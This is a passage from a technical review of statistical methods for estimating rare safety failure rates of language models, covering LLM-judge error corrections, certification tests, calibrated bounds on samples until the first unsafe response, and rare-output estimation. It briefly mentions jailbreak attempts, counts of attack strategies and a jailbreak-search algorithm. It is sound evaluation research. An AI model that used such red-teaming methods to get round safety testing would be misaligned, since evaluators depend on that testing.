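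Shen and colleagues do this with constrained maximum likelihood. For each of the judge's two rates, they calculate a Bayesian interval from the human-labelled responses with a uniform prior, as in the previous section, but they take the central 75% instead of 95%. They then allow only values inside that interval. For example, if people find two failures among 200 responses, and the judge flagged both of them and 20 of the 198 safe responses, the limits are 50% to 96% for TPR and about 8% to 13% for FPR. The limits tighten as people label more responses. They come from the same human labels as the rest of the likelihood, so they add no outside knowledge of the judge. They are meant to keep the estimates away from extreme values when labels are scarce.

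Constraining the judge's TPR and FPR introduces some bias. Shen and colleagues analyse a simpler version, in which the evaluator fixes both rates at single values. For a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a failure rate of 50%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, their formulas give a standard error of 0.6 points if the fixed values are right, compared with 3.0 for the unconstrained method. If the evaluator sets the FPR 2 points wrong, the estimate has a bias of about 1.2 points. With 100 human labels, the overall error is still smaller than the unconstrained method's. With enough human labels, the unconstrained method becomes more accurate, because its error keeps shrinking while the bias from the wrong FPR remains.

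At a failure rate of 1%, the trade-off is a bad one because the same error in the FPR causes a bias of about 2 percentage points, twice the failure rate itself. An error in the TPR matters much less. Shen and colleagues show that its effect is θ/(1 − θ) times that of an equal error in the FPR, which is 1/99 here. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover the 75% limits they use.

They also offer a stratified version for judges that are more reliable on some responses than on others. It sorts responses into equal-sized groups by the judge's confidence, applies the method within each group, and averages the results.

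### Simulations in which the judge's errors cancel

The main simulations covered three settings, each with two equally large groups of responses, or strata. In each of 10,000 repeats, Shen and colleagues drew 10,000 labels from the judge alone and a small set of paired judge and human labels. The last column of the table gives the average uncorrected estimate from the judge's labels, calculated with the flag-rate formula. The true failure rate is 50% in all three settings.

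| Setting | Failure rate in each stratum | TPR | FPR | Uncorrected flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 60% | 90%, 90% | 10%, 10% | 50% |
| B | 50%, 50% | 95%, 85% | 5%, 15% | 50% |
| C | 40%, 60% | 95%, 85% | 5%, 15% | 49% |

Constrained maximum likelihood matched or beat PPI++ in every setting, and the stratified version did better still, especially in B and C, where the judge's reliability varies. Hardly any method showed bias, so the differences came from variance. In a further simulation without strata, at the same 50% rate, estimates using the judge had a standard deviation of 5.8 points with 25 human labels, 4.3 with 50 and 3.1 with 100, whereas counting failures in the human labels alone would give 10, 7.1 and 5 points.

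But the uncorrected judge would have done better than all of these. With 10,000 labels its standard error is half a point, and in settings A and B it has no bias. Even in C its typical error is only about 1.1 points. Shen and colleagues write that the simpler methods, apart from one that knows the judge's true error rates, generally had larger errors than theirs. By this arithmetic, the uncorrected judge must be another exception. At a failure rate of 50%, this judge's false alarms and misses cancel, so the settings contain almost no bias to correct. They are a fair test of how much variance each correction adds, but an evaluator who relied on these simulations alone would have no reason to correct the judge.

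Lee and colleagues' simulation is a better test of the correction because it varied the true accuracy from 0% to 100%, in steps of 5 points. Their judge recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Each of the 10,000 repeats had 1,000 test responses and 200 with human labels. To calculate their interval, they add the two sources of variance in the Rogan-Gladen estimate. They also add one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data for each of the judge's error rates, so that neither rate can be estimated as exactly 0% or 100%. Coverage was close to 95% at every accuracy. At all but a few accuracies, an interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value.

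The 200 human-labelled responses in the coverage test were always 100 correct and 100 incorrect. At a failure rate of 5%, people would have to label about 2,000 randomly sampled responses to find 100 failures, and at 1% about 10,000. The good coverage near the ends of the range therefore depends on having known failures from another source.

### The same judge at a failure rate of 1%

If the true failure rate is 1%, the same judge, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, flags 10.8% of responses, and eleven out of twelve flags are false alarms. The Rogan-Gladen formula returns exactly 1% if the evaluator knows both error rates. It returns 3.4% if the evaluator believes the FPR is 8%, and −1.5%, an impossible failure rate, if they believe it is 12%.

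Errors of this size are normal. With 200 human labels, about 198 responses are safe, and an FPR estimated from them has a standard error of 2.1 points. The TPR is harder to estimate, because only two failures are expected, and 13% of such samples contain none, which makes an estimate impossible. When the TPR can be estimated, an error in it has little effect on the corrected rate. Mistaking a TPR of 90% for 70% would move the corrected rate only from 1% to 1.3%.

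The variance formulas show what this does to each method. The following standard errors, in percentage points, are for this judge with 200 human labels and 10,000 judge labels:

| Method | Failure rate 50% | Failure rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Counting human labels only | 3.5 | 0.70 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| PPI | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| PPI++ or unconstrained maximum likelihood | 2.2 | 0.68 |

Every method beats counting failures in the human-labelled data alone when the failure rate is 50%, but at 1%, Rogan-Gladen and PPI are three to four times worse than counting. PPI++ avoids this because the best λ falls to about 0.08, which gives the judge's labels so little weight that the 10,000 extra labels add almost nothing. The table uses large-sample formulas, so actual performance with two expected failures could be worse than it shows.

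More human labels would make Rogan-Gladen more precise, but they would do the same for simple counting. At this failure rate, reducing the standard error to a quarter of a percentage point would take about 1,600 human labels with simple counting and about 22,500 with Rogan-Gladen, however many judge labels are available.

Lee and colleagues give a general condition for when the Rogan-Gladen correction has a lower variance than counting. If the judge is equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses, and there are unlimited judge labels and many human ones, the condition depends only on the judge's accuracy and the failure rate. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps if the failure rate is between 17% and 83%. For a failure rate of 1%, the judge has to be right more than 99% of the time on both kinds of response.

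Constrained maximum likelihood was meant for cases with few labels. In an appendix, Shen and colleagues tested it at a failure rate of 1%, using one excellent judge and one poor judge, 10,000 judge labels and 1,000 repeats. The estimates averaged between 1.7% and 2.2%, about double the true rate. The table below shows the root mean squared error in percentage points. The last row gives the error from counting human labels only, calculated with the usual formula.

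| | 25 human labels | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with TPR 99%, FPR 1% | 12.1 | 9.9 | 7.7 |
| Judge with TPR 70%, FPR 30% | 5.1 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| Counting human labels only | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

An evaluator who always answered "0%" would have a typical error of 1 point. With the better judge, the mean squared error fell by 59% between 25 and 100 labels, as Shen and colleagues emphasise, but it was still about 60 times as large as it would have been from counting.

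A modest average alongside a huge typical error suggests that a few runs went badly wrong. For the better judge, the numbers would fit if about 15, 10 and 6 of the 1,000 runs ended near 100% and the rest were close to the truth. If so, the problem is probably in the numerical search for the maximum of the likelihood, because the likelihood itself makes a failure rate near 100% practically impossible once people have found 24 or 25 out of 25 responses safe. Shen and colleagues report no failed runs, and say instead that a human sample with very few failures may be too weak to estimate the three unknowns. The published averages aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

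The same reading would explain why the poor judge's error rose when human labels increased from 50 to 100. With so few bad runs, two or three more could produce the increase by chance. At a failure rate of 2%, with the better judge and 100 labels, the typical error was 1.2 points, slightly less than the 1.4 points from counting. The method can therefore work at low rates, but an evaluator cannot tell from a single result whether it came from a bad run.

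### Tests on human-labelled data

For a test with a real judge's mistakes, Shen and colleagues used three collections with human labels:

| Collection | What counts as a failure | Target models | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw Toxic Comment | the target misclassifies a comment as toxic or not | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Hate Speech Offensive | the target misclassifies a tweet as hate speech or not | the same two | the same two |
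| SafeRLHF | the target gives an unsafe response | Alpaca-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |

Only the SafeRLHF test estimates a safety failure rate in the sense of how often a model gives harmful answers. In the other two tests, the target is a small classifier, and the estimate is of its error rate. The judge receives the comment and the target's verdict, and any disagreement with that verdict counts as a flag.

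The reference value was again the failure rate over the full collection, and each repeat used only a few of the collection's human labels. On Jigsaw and SafeRLHF, constrained maximum likelihood reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. The stratified version, with three strata, reduced it by up to 23% on Jigsaw and by a little over 30% on SafeRLHF. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. Results on Hate Speech Offensive were in the same direction.

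Nearly all of the error is variance, which is inversely proportional to the number of human labels, so these gains can be expressed as extra labels. A 9% reduction in error is equivalent to about 10% more human labels, and a 30% reduction to about 43% more. With a 30% reduction, an evaluator using the stratified method with 100 labels would do as well as one using PPI++ with about 143. That is useful, but if the reduction is only 9%, a cautious evaluator might prefer to pay for ten more labels and use PPI++, which is simpler.

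Some of the gain from stratifying comes from how the human labels are allocated. For their main results, Shen and colleagues gave more labels to groups in which the judge was less sure. When they instead allocated labels in proportion to group size, the gain on SafeRLHF remained clear, but on Jigsaw the methods became hard to tell apart. The advantage of stratifying in the simulations therefore carries over to real judges only in some cases.

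Alpaca-7B dates from 2023, and the two classifiers have at most about a billion parameters, so the results are evidence about the estimation methods, not about how safe current models are. Newer models may also fail more rarely and in ways that are harder for a judge to recognise, which would make an evaluator's situation closer to the 1% example than to these tests.

Lee and colleagues checked their intervals on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses. They estimated each model's win rate, treating the users' votes as the truth and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They split the data at random 100 times, each time using 10% of the votes to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest to test the result. Coverage for the six models was between 95% and 99%, which is consistent with their simulation, within the precision that 100 splits allow. But the intervals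 were wide, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points.

They also compared seven judges, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.6, and found that none met the condition for the correction to beat a simple count of the same number of human votes. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier test for the judge. The correction was valid in both cases.

### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

Evaluators sometimes only need to know whether the failure rate is below an agreed limit L. *Noisy but Valid* turns the judge correction into a test for this. The serious mistake is false certification, which means declaring that a model's failure rate is below the limit when it is not. The test aims to keep the probability of this mistake at 5%.

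If the failure rate were exactly L, the judge would flag a share f_L = FPR + (TPR − FPR)L. The test certifies the model only if the observed flag rate falls below

$$f_L - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{f_L(1-f_L)}{n} + \frac{L^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1} + \frac{(1-L)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}}$$

where m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of failures and safe responses among the human labels. The evaluator puts in the estimated TPR and FPR. The second and third terms under the root make the test stricter when few human labels are available.

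The simulated example used a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. For a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, f_L is 30%. If 25 of the human-labelled responses are failures, the model passes only if the judge flags less than 25% of responses, which corresponds to a corrected failure rate of 18.8%. A test using only the 100 human labels would require a failure rate below 17.9%, so here the judge makes it slightly easier for a good model to pass.

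*Noisy but Valid* reports that false certification stayed under control in the simulations, and at the 5% level on Jigsaw, Hate Speech Offensive and SafeRLHF. The simulated and real tests also agreed on how often each method wrongly refused a good model. The judge-based test beat human labels alone only when the judge was good enough. Tests built on PPI usually did better than either, and a test given the judge's true error rates did best. The gap between that test and the others comes from having to estimate TPR and FPR from so few labels.

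*Noisy but Valid* calls its control of false certification a finite-sample guarantee, but its theorem allows a false certification rate of 5% plus an error term. That term shrinks with the square roots of the numbers of judge labels, human-labelled safe responses and human-labelled failures, so with only two human-labelled failures it may still be large. The paper acknowledges that its normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggests Clopper-Pearson bounds as a remedy for future work.

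The test has a more practical problem when the limit is low. Suppose the limit is 2%, the true rate is 1%, and the evaluator has 200 human labels, two of which are failures. With the same judge, f_L is 11.6% and the threshold for passing is about 8%. This is below the judge's false-positive rate of 10%, so even a model with no safety failures would usually fail the test. Under the paper's condition for preferring the judge, a judge that caught every failure would still need a false-positive rate below about 1% to be more useful here than the human labels alone.

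The control also assumes that the evaluator did not choose the judge using the same human labels. In the Jigsaw experiments, different prompts gave the judge noticeably different error rates, so an evaluator may want to try several and keep the best. *Noisy but Valid* requires a separate set of labels for that choice, or a statistical correction for the number of judges tried.

### Human labels from a different source

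All the calculations so far assume that the human-labelled responses come from the same population as the rest. If a random sample contains only two failures, an evaluator may prefer to collect failures on purpose, for instance from jailbreak attempts, until half of the human-labelled responses are unsafe. This gives a much better estimate of the TPR. But the failure rate among the human-labelled responses is then 50%, while the rate in the test may still be 1%.

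Lee and colleagues show that such a shift affects the methods very differently. In the 1% example, the judge flags 10.8% of the test responses. Its errors cancel in the half-unsafe human-labelled set, so PPI subtracts nothing and gives 10.8%. PPI++ does even worse, giving about 19%, because it starts from the 50% unsafe rate in the human labels. Rogan-Gladen uses only the judge's TPR and FPR, and it gives 1%. Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations that held the test accuracy at 50% and varied the accuracy in the human-labelled set from 25% to 75%. Only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased. The likelihood methods described above would also go wrong, because they use a single θ for both sets.

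This reverses the ranking by Chen and colleagues, in which Rogan-Gladen came last. Their result holds when the human-labelled responses are a random sample of all the responses, and PPI's advantage comes from using the failure rate in that sample. An evaluator whose failures were collected deliberately cannot use that rate and has to accept the larger variance.

Rogan-Gladen makes its own assumption, that the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues justify it by pointing out that the evaluator uses the same judge with the same prompt throughout. They also note that a judge's verdict can depend on things such as the length or style of a response. Their simulation used constant error rates, so it could not test the assumption.

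For example, setting B has two equal strata, one with an FPR of 5% and the other with an FPR of 15%. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% in both strata, and all the human labels come from the first. The overall flag rate is still 10.8%, but the evaluator now corrects it with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, and reports 6.4%.

When failures are rare, matching the test's FPR matters much more than matching its TPR. At a failure rate of 1%, an error in the FPR affects the estimate about 99 times as much as an equal error in the TPR. Safe responses are also easy to find in a random sample, so an evaluator could estimate the FPR from randomly chosen test responses and use deliberately collected failures only to estimate the TPR.

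## How many samples until the first unsafe response: one method tested on both kinds of data

The corrections in the previous section estimate one failure rate for a whole set of prompts. If users can regenerate an answer as often as they like, a developer may also want to know how many times someone can repeat a particular prompt before an unsafe response appears. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that predicts a lower bound on this number from the prompt alone. The paper tests the method on simulated prompts with known failure probabilities and on real prompts given to a small language model, so the two kinds of test can be compared for a single method.

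### From a probability to a waiting time

Let T be the number of responses to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. If the responses are independent and each is unsafe with probability q, T follows a geometric distribution with an average of 1/q. T is at least L when the first L − 1 responses are all safe, so

$$\Pr(T \ge L) = (1-q)^{L-1}$$

A 90% lower bound is the largest L for which this probability is at least 90%. At a per-prompt failure probability of 0.001 the average wait is 1,000 responses, but the 90% bound is only 106. The chance of 105 safe responses in a row is 0.999 to the power of 105, or 90.03%, and one more response takes it just below 90%. For any permitted miss rate τ, the bound is

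$$L_\tau = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1-\tau)}{\log(1-q)} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With τ at 10% and rare failures, this is about a tenth of the average wait.

For independent responses, the bound and q therefore carry the same information. The waiting time is more general because it is still defined when responses depend on each other and no single q describes them. For example, a chat product may take earlier answers into account when it regenerates one, or an attacker may rewrite the prompt after each refusal.

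An evaluator doesn't know q for a new prompt X, so a model has to predict the bound L(X) from the prompt. The aim is for Pr(T ≥ L(X)) to be at least 90%, over both the choice of prompt and the tested model's responses. If the evaluator drew many new prompts and sampled responses to each until one was unsafe, the bound should hold for at least about 90% of the prompts. Because this is an average over prompts, the bound may hold much less often for some than for others.

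### Waits that end too early

The evaluator can rarely keep sampling until a failure occurs. If a prompt fails once in a million responses and the evaluator samples ten, the chance of seeing a failure is about 1 in 100,000. After ten safe responses, the evaluator knows only that T is greater than 10. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Censoring also occurs when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive, and survival analysis is the field that deals with it.

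Dropping the censored prompts would make the average wait until the first unsafe response look far too short. Suppose every prompt has a failure probability of 0.001 per response and the evaluator stops at 100 responses. About 9.5% of prompts will have failed by then, after about 50 responses on average, although the true average wait is 1,000 responses. Recording the other prompts as failures at response 100 would also make the average far too low.

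A standard remedy is the Kaplan-Meier estimator. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illicit tasks, applies it to the number of attack strategies an evaluator tries before the first one works. If n_k scenarios are still unbroken when strategy k begins and d_k of them break at that point, the estimated share that survives s strategies is

$$\prod_{k \le s}\left(1 - \frac{d_k}{n_k}\right)$$

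This gives one curve for the whole set of scenarios, so an evaluator can't use it to identify which prompts are dangerous. Davidov and colleagues need a separate prediction for each prompt to do that.

### Predicting and then correcting

The evaluator first splits the prompts at random into a training set and a calibration set, then samples many responses to each training prompt and trains a model to predict the failure probability from the prompt. The formula above turns each prediction into a bound for any level τ. Using the bound at τ = 10% directly is what Davidov and colleagues call the uncalibrated method, and its accuracy depends on the predictions. If the true failure probability is 0.002 and the model predicts 0.001, the bound of 106 will hold 81% of the time instead of 90%.

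The method uses the calibration set to measure how often the bounds actually fail. Checking a bound takes far fewer responses than observing T, because the evaluator can stop once the number of responses reaches the bound. The evaluator doesn't know the right level τ beforehand, so the method sets a high level in advance, about 56% in both experiments, and plans enough responses to check every bound up to that level. For a prompt with a predicted failure probability of 0.001, this means 826 responses. A fixed cap M limits the number of planned responses for prompts that look very safe, and no bound can exceed M.

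The budget usually won't cover all these plans. Sampling fewer responses than planned could leave some bounds unchecked, so the method gives each prompt either all k of its planned samples, with probability π, or none. Davidov and colleagues choose the probabilities that minimise the average of 1/π within the budget, because this average determines the variance of the estimated miss rate if all prompts have the same chance of a miss. The resulting π is proportional to 1/√k, up to a maximum of 1.

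Suppose that half of 1,000 calibration prompts need 100 responses each, the other half need 400, and the budget is 100,000 responses. The best sampling probabilities are 2/3 for the 100-response prompts and 1/3 for the 400-response prompts, which give an average 1/π of 2.25. Allocating the same expected number of responses to each prompt would mean sampling every 100-response prompt and a quarter of the 400-response prompts, which would give an average 1/π of 2.5.

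Expensive prompts are now underrepresented among those sampled, and they are also the ones that the model considers safest. Weights correct for this. A prompt with a one-in-three chance of selection counts three times, since it stands for two others like it that got no responses. The estimated miss rate at level τ is

$$\hat m(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sampled } i}\frac{1}{\pi_i}\,\mathbf{1}\{T_i < L_\tau(X_i)\}$$

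where n counts all calibration prompts, including those without responses, and the last factor is 1 if an unsafe response came before the bound and 0 otherwise. If 10 of about 333 sampled cheap prompts miss their bound, and 25 of about 167 expensive ones do, the estimate is (10 × 1.5 + 25 × 3)/1,000, or 9%. Without weights it would be 35/500, or 7%.

Finally, the method raises τ from zero and keeps the highest value reached before the estimated miss rate exceeds 10%. If a model predicted half the true failure probability for every prompt, the method would choose a τ of about 5%, and the bound of 106 in the earlier example would fall to the correct value of 53. Computing the bound for a new prompt then takes only one prediction and no sampling.

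### What the guarantee requires

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the share of new prompts for which the bound holds is at least

$$90\% - \sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

where γ is the largest weight any prompt can have. The cap M keeps γ down, because with n calibration prompts and a total budget of B responses the largest weight is at most nM/B, or 1 if that is smaller. A higher cap allows longer bounds but weakens the guarantee.

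The proof requires that the calibration prompts and the new prompts are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the evaluator sets each prompt's number of responses without looking at the responses. An evaluator who sampled a prompt for longer because its first answers seemed borderline would break the second condition. Stopping at the first unsafe response is allowed, since T is then known. The responses to a prompt don't have to be independent of each other. The guarantee also holds when the predictions are inaccurate, though a poor model can make the bounds too short to be useful.

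The term under the square root can be large. The simulation below had 45,000 calibration prompts and a largest weight of 10, so with δ at 5%, the guaranteed coverage is 78%. The test on real prompts had about 19,900 calibration prompts and a largest weight of 2, which gives a guarantee of 86%. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the method's actual coverage is closer to 90% than these guarantees.

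### The simulated prompts

Davidov and colleagues generated 100,000 simulated prompts, each consisting of a failure probability and ten numerical features. For 90% of the prompts, which they describe as high-risk, the failure probability lay between 0.0001 and 0.001, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The other 10% had probabilities between 0.000001 and 0.00001. The waiting times, meaning the number of samples until the first unsafe response, came from geometric distributions. The features were noisy measurements of the likely waiting time, so a model could learn to predict the risk from them only roughly.

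The experimenters trained a small neural network on 45,000 prompts with 500 simulated responses each, then used another 45,000 prompts for calibration and 10,000 for testing. They knew q for every test prompt, so they could calculate the exact probability that its bound would hold, without sampling any responses. They repeated the calibration 20 times on the same data split and tried average budgets from 10 to 1,200 responses per prompt.

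The uncalibrated bounds held for less than 90% of prompts. Three simpler ways of spending the calibration budget served as comparisons:

- The naive version draws a random limit for each prompt from a geometric distribution, whatever the prompt. Its coverage was far too low at small budgets and too high at large ones.
- The basic version plans a number of responses for each prompt, as the full method does, but aims to spend about the same on every prompt and has no cap. Its coverage was around 90% at medium and large budgets, with a lot of variation between runs.
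- The trimmed version adds the cap, which brought coverage close to 90%.

The full method, which Davidov and colleagues call "Optimized", had coverage close to 90% with the least variation.

The naive version did so badly because its weights can be very large. A prompt with a failure probability of 0.0001 has a 90% bound of 1,054. If the random limits average 100 responses, only about one in 40,000 is high enough to check that bound. A prompt that gets such a limit has a weight of about 40,000, so with 45,000 calibration prompts, that one prompt could change the whole estimate.

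If the published settings are right, coverage at the smallest budget must have been well above 90%. That budget averages 10 responses per prompt and the largest weight is 10, so no bound can exceed 100 responses. The simulated failures are so rare that even if every prompt received a bound of 100, the bounds would hold about 97% of the time. This cap keeps coverage above 90% until the budget reaches about 30 responses per prompt. Below that budget, the method is conservative, with bounds lower than they need to be.

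Davidov and colleagues also used the known probabilities to check the length of their bounds, since a bound of 1 always holds but is not useful. They compared their bounds with those of an ideal predictor that knows each q, and with those from calibration on an unlimited budget. The average bound approached both as the budget grew. In another test, they varied the largest permitted weight with a budget of 1,000 responses per prompt. Larger weights gave longer bounds but more variable coverage. The full method's coverage with a largest weight of 100 was about as stable as the trimmed version's with 10, and its bounds were much longer.

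An experiment with a fixed split between calibration and test prompts measures only the randomness of the calibration step, so Davidov and colleagues repeated theirs with 20 different splits. The results were similar, but 20 repeats are too few to check a statement about 95% of datasets.

### The real prompts

For real data, Davidov and colleagues used the 99,442 items of RealToxicityPrompts, which also appeared in the *CELEUS* experiments. Each item is a sentence cut in two, and the model has to complete the first half. They chose a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, because the experiment required about 30 million responses. The Detoxify classifier scored each completion for toxicity, and a score above 0.5 counted as unsafe.

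Their predictor was ModernBERT, a language model designed for tasks such as classification. They used half the prompts for training, with 500 responses each, or about 25 million responses for training alone. They used another tenth of the prompts to decide when to stop training, a fifth for calibration and a fifth for testing.

Nobody knows q for these prompts, so checking whether a bound holds requires generating responses up to that bound. Davidov and colleagues stopped at 2,400 responses per test prompt. The full method capped its bounds at twice the average budget, which was at most 1,200, so they never exceeded this limit and their coverage could be counted directly. With about 19,900 test prompts, the sampling error is around 0.2 percentage points. The uncalibrated and naive bounds had no cap. If a predicted bound was 5,000 and the first 2,400 responses were safe, the outcome remained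 unknown. Counting all such cases as misses gives a lower limit for coverage, and counting them as successes gives an upper limit.

Over five runs, the full method's bounds again held for close to 90% of prompts at all budgets, with little variation. The naive version's bounds again held for too few prompts at small budgets. The uncalibrated bounds held for more than 90% of prompts, whereas in the simulation they had held for fewer. They were lower than necessary, and with a large enough budget the full method produced higher bounds that still held for about 90% of prompts.

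### Opposite errors in the predictor

| | Simulated prompts | Real prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the waiting times | geometric distributions | responses from Llama 3.2 1B |
| How coverage was measured | exactly, from known probabilities | by sampling, up to 2,400 responses |
| Guaranteed coverage (δ = 5%) | 78% | 86% |
| Uncalibrated predictor | below 90% | above 90% |
| Full method | close to 90% | close to 90% |

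Davidov and colleagues don't explain why the predictor erred in opposite directions, but their settings suggest some reasons. They mention that the network's prediction error was large on the simulated data. Failures there were so rare that about 85% of the training prompts would produce none in 500 responses, which left the network little to learn from. For coverage to fall below 90%, the network must have underestimated the risk of many prompts.

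On the real prompts, the predicted waits tended to be short. One possible cause is that a model trained on average failure rates gives cautious bounds when it can't distinguish dangerous prompts from safe ones. Suppose 95 of 100 similar-looking prompts never fail and the other five fail 2% of the time. The average failure rate is 0.1%, so a well-trained model would give all 100 prompts a lower bound of 106 samples. This bound always holds for the 95 safe prompts and about 12% of the time for the other five, so overall coverage is 95.6%. The same effect must have been present in the simulation, where the features were noisy, but underestimated failure rates outweighed it there.

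The simulation shows that uncalibrated predictions can be too optimistic, although the real results alone might suggest that they are wasteful but safe. The same problem can occur with real data. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) predicts an upper bound on the number of steps an AI agent needs to complete a task. On real software-engineering and document-retrieval tasks, the actual number of steps exceeded the uncalibrated bounds more often than intended. The direction of the error seems to depend on the predictor and the data, so an evaluator can't know it in advance. This makes the agreement between the two main experiments more convincing, because calibration had to lengthen the bounds in one and shorten them in the other.

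The simulation was also the only test that could show how close the bounds came to the best possible ones. The true probabilities are unknown for real prompts, so an evaluator would see only the average coverage. A method could reach 90% coverage and still set the bound far too high for a dangerous prompt and far too low for a safe one.

Unlike the simulation, the real test predicted an actual model's failures from actual text, but those failures were much more common than the simulated ones. At the smallest budget, 10 responses per prompt, no bound could exceed 20. Coverage near 90% therefore means that close to a tenth of the test prompts produced a toxic completion within 19 responses. Even the riskiest simulated prompts, with a failure probability of 0.001, would fail that early only 2% of the time. Davidov and colleagues designed the method for aligned models that may fail once in a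 million responses, but only the simulation included failure rates close to that.

### Conditions that neither experiment varied

Both main experiments used independent responses. The simulation drew waiting times from geometric distributions, and Llama answered the same prompt from scratch each time. The proof also covers dependent responses, but no result shows how useful the bounds would be in that case. The predictor converts a single failure probability into a bound, but that probability changes as an attacker improves with practice. Calibration should still bring average coverage to about 90%, perhaps by making many of the bounds very low.

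The unsafe labels on the real prompts came from Detoxify alone, because people could not have read millions of completions. Waiting times are especially sensitive to false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, a prompt that never fails still gets a bound of 106 samples. Davidov and colleagues suggest testing the bounds against human labels in future work.

Calibration and test prompts came from random splits of the same collection, so neither experiment tested what happens when users change their habits. Maor Lotan and colleagues address this problem for agents by updating the bounds as new tasks arrive. When a task exceeds its bound, later bounds become more conservative, and a weighted correction again accounts for tasks that stopped early. Their guarantee doesn't require all tasks to come from one distribution. In runs of 1,000 real tasks, coverage was close to the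 90% target. But the guarantee applies to average coverage over the whole sequence, so it could hold even if the bounds often failed just after a change. They also assume a reliable checker. Their experiments measured the time to success, but they suggest that the same approach could bound the time to unsafe behaviour.

Someone who uses the bounds is most likely to be misled by the lack of results on coverage within groups of prompts. Suppose half of all prompts have a failure probability of 0.001 and half have 0.003, and the predictor can't distinguish them. The highest shared bound with 90% average coverage is 54 responses, which holds for 94.8% of the safer prompts and 85.3% of the riskier ones. Davidov and colleagues warn that an evaluator can't pick out the prompts with especially high or low bounds and assume that 90% coverage still applies to them. A developer who relaxed safety checks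 for prompts with high bounds would be making that assumption. The experimenters could have measured the problem in the simulation, because they knew the failure probability of every test prompt, but the published results give only averages over all of them.

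## Generated prompts given to real models

Davidov and colleagues knew the failure probabilities of their simulated prompts but not of their real ones. An evaluator can combine some of the advantages of simulated and real data by generating prompts from a formula or template and giving them to a real model. Suppose a template asks how to make one of 500 dangerous substances, in one of 20 languages, on behalf of someone in one of 10 professions, with all combinations equally likely. The template has 100,000 versions, so the failure rate over all of them is well defined. If responses are cheap, the evaluator can run every version and count the failures. For a larger distribution, the evaluator can closely estimate the rate from billions of random draws. The resulting rate is the reference value for checking methods that need far fewer responses.

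### Rare outputs of very small models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced this test for language models. Wu and Hilton wanted methods for outputs too rare to find by random sampling, but they chose tiny models so that they could still find the true probabilities. Their three models had one, two and four layers, whereas large language models have dozens. The "failure" was a harmless event in which the model's next token (a word or part of a word) was a particular target token. The model always picked the token with the highest logit, or score, so only the prompt was random.

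The tests used eight prompt distributions, with 21 to 34 tokens per prompt and each token drawn independently. One produced strings of hexadecimal characters, another produced English words in random order, and a third began with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continued in capital letters. Each model was run on about 4.3 billion random prompts from each distribution. Up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 were then chosen as targets.

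Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 calls to the model. If the target's probability is one in 10 million, 65,000 random prompts have less than a 1% chance of producing it even once. The reference values are much more precise because they come from 4.3 billion prompts, but they are less precise for rarer tokens. A token with a probability of one in 100,000 appears about 43,000 times in that sample, which gives a standard error of about half a percent of the value. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears about four times, and the standard error is about half the value.

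Two of the four methods use importance sampling. Suppose a model fails whenever one slot of the prompt holds a particular word, and the slot has 1,000 equally likely words. The failure rate is 0.1%, and 400 random prompts will probably contain no failures. An evaluator who puts that word in half of the prompts will see about 200. The word is now 500 times as common as it was originally, so each failure gets a weight of 1/500, and the estimate is 200/500 divided by 400, or 0.1%. The standard error is a twentieth of the estimate. The evaluator needs each prompt's probability under both distributions to calculate the weights, so the method suits generated prompts, whose probabilities are known.

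In practice the evaluator doesn't know which words cause failures. Wu and Hilton's first method uses gradients, which show approximately how much each token in each position would raise the target's logit. If p is the original probability of token x in position i and s is this effect, the new sampling probability is

$$q_i(x) \propto p_i(x)\,\exp\left(\frac{s_i(x)}{T}\right)$$

where a lower T favours the promising tokens more strongly. The positions remain independent, so the method can miss a target that appears only when two tokens occur together. The second method, Metropolis-Hastings importance sampling, scores whole prompts by the target's logit. It takes a random walk through the possible prompts, changing one token at a time, and spends most of its time on those with high scores. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks.

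The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary prompts, so they don't need to find one that produces the target. Quadratic logit decomposition runs about 65,000 random prompts through the model and records the internal vector from which the model computes its logits for each one. It splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The calculation is right only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. A simpler baseline fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

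### How close the estimates came

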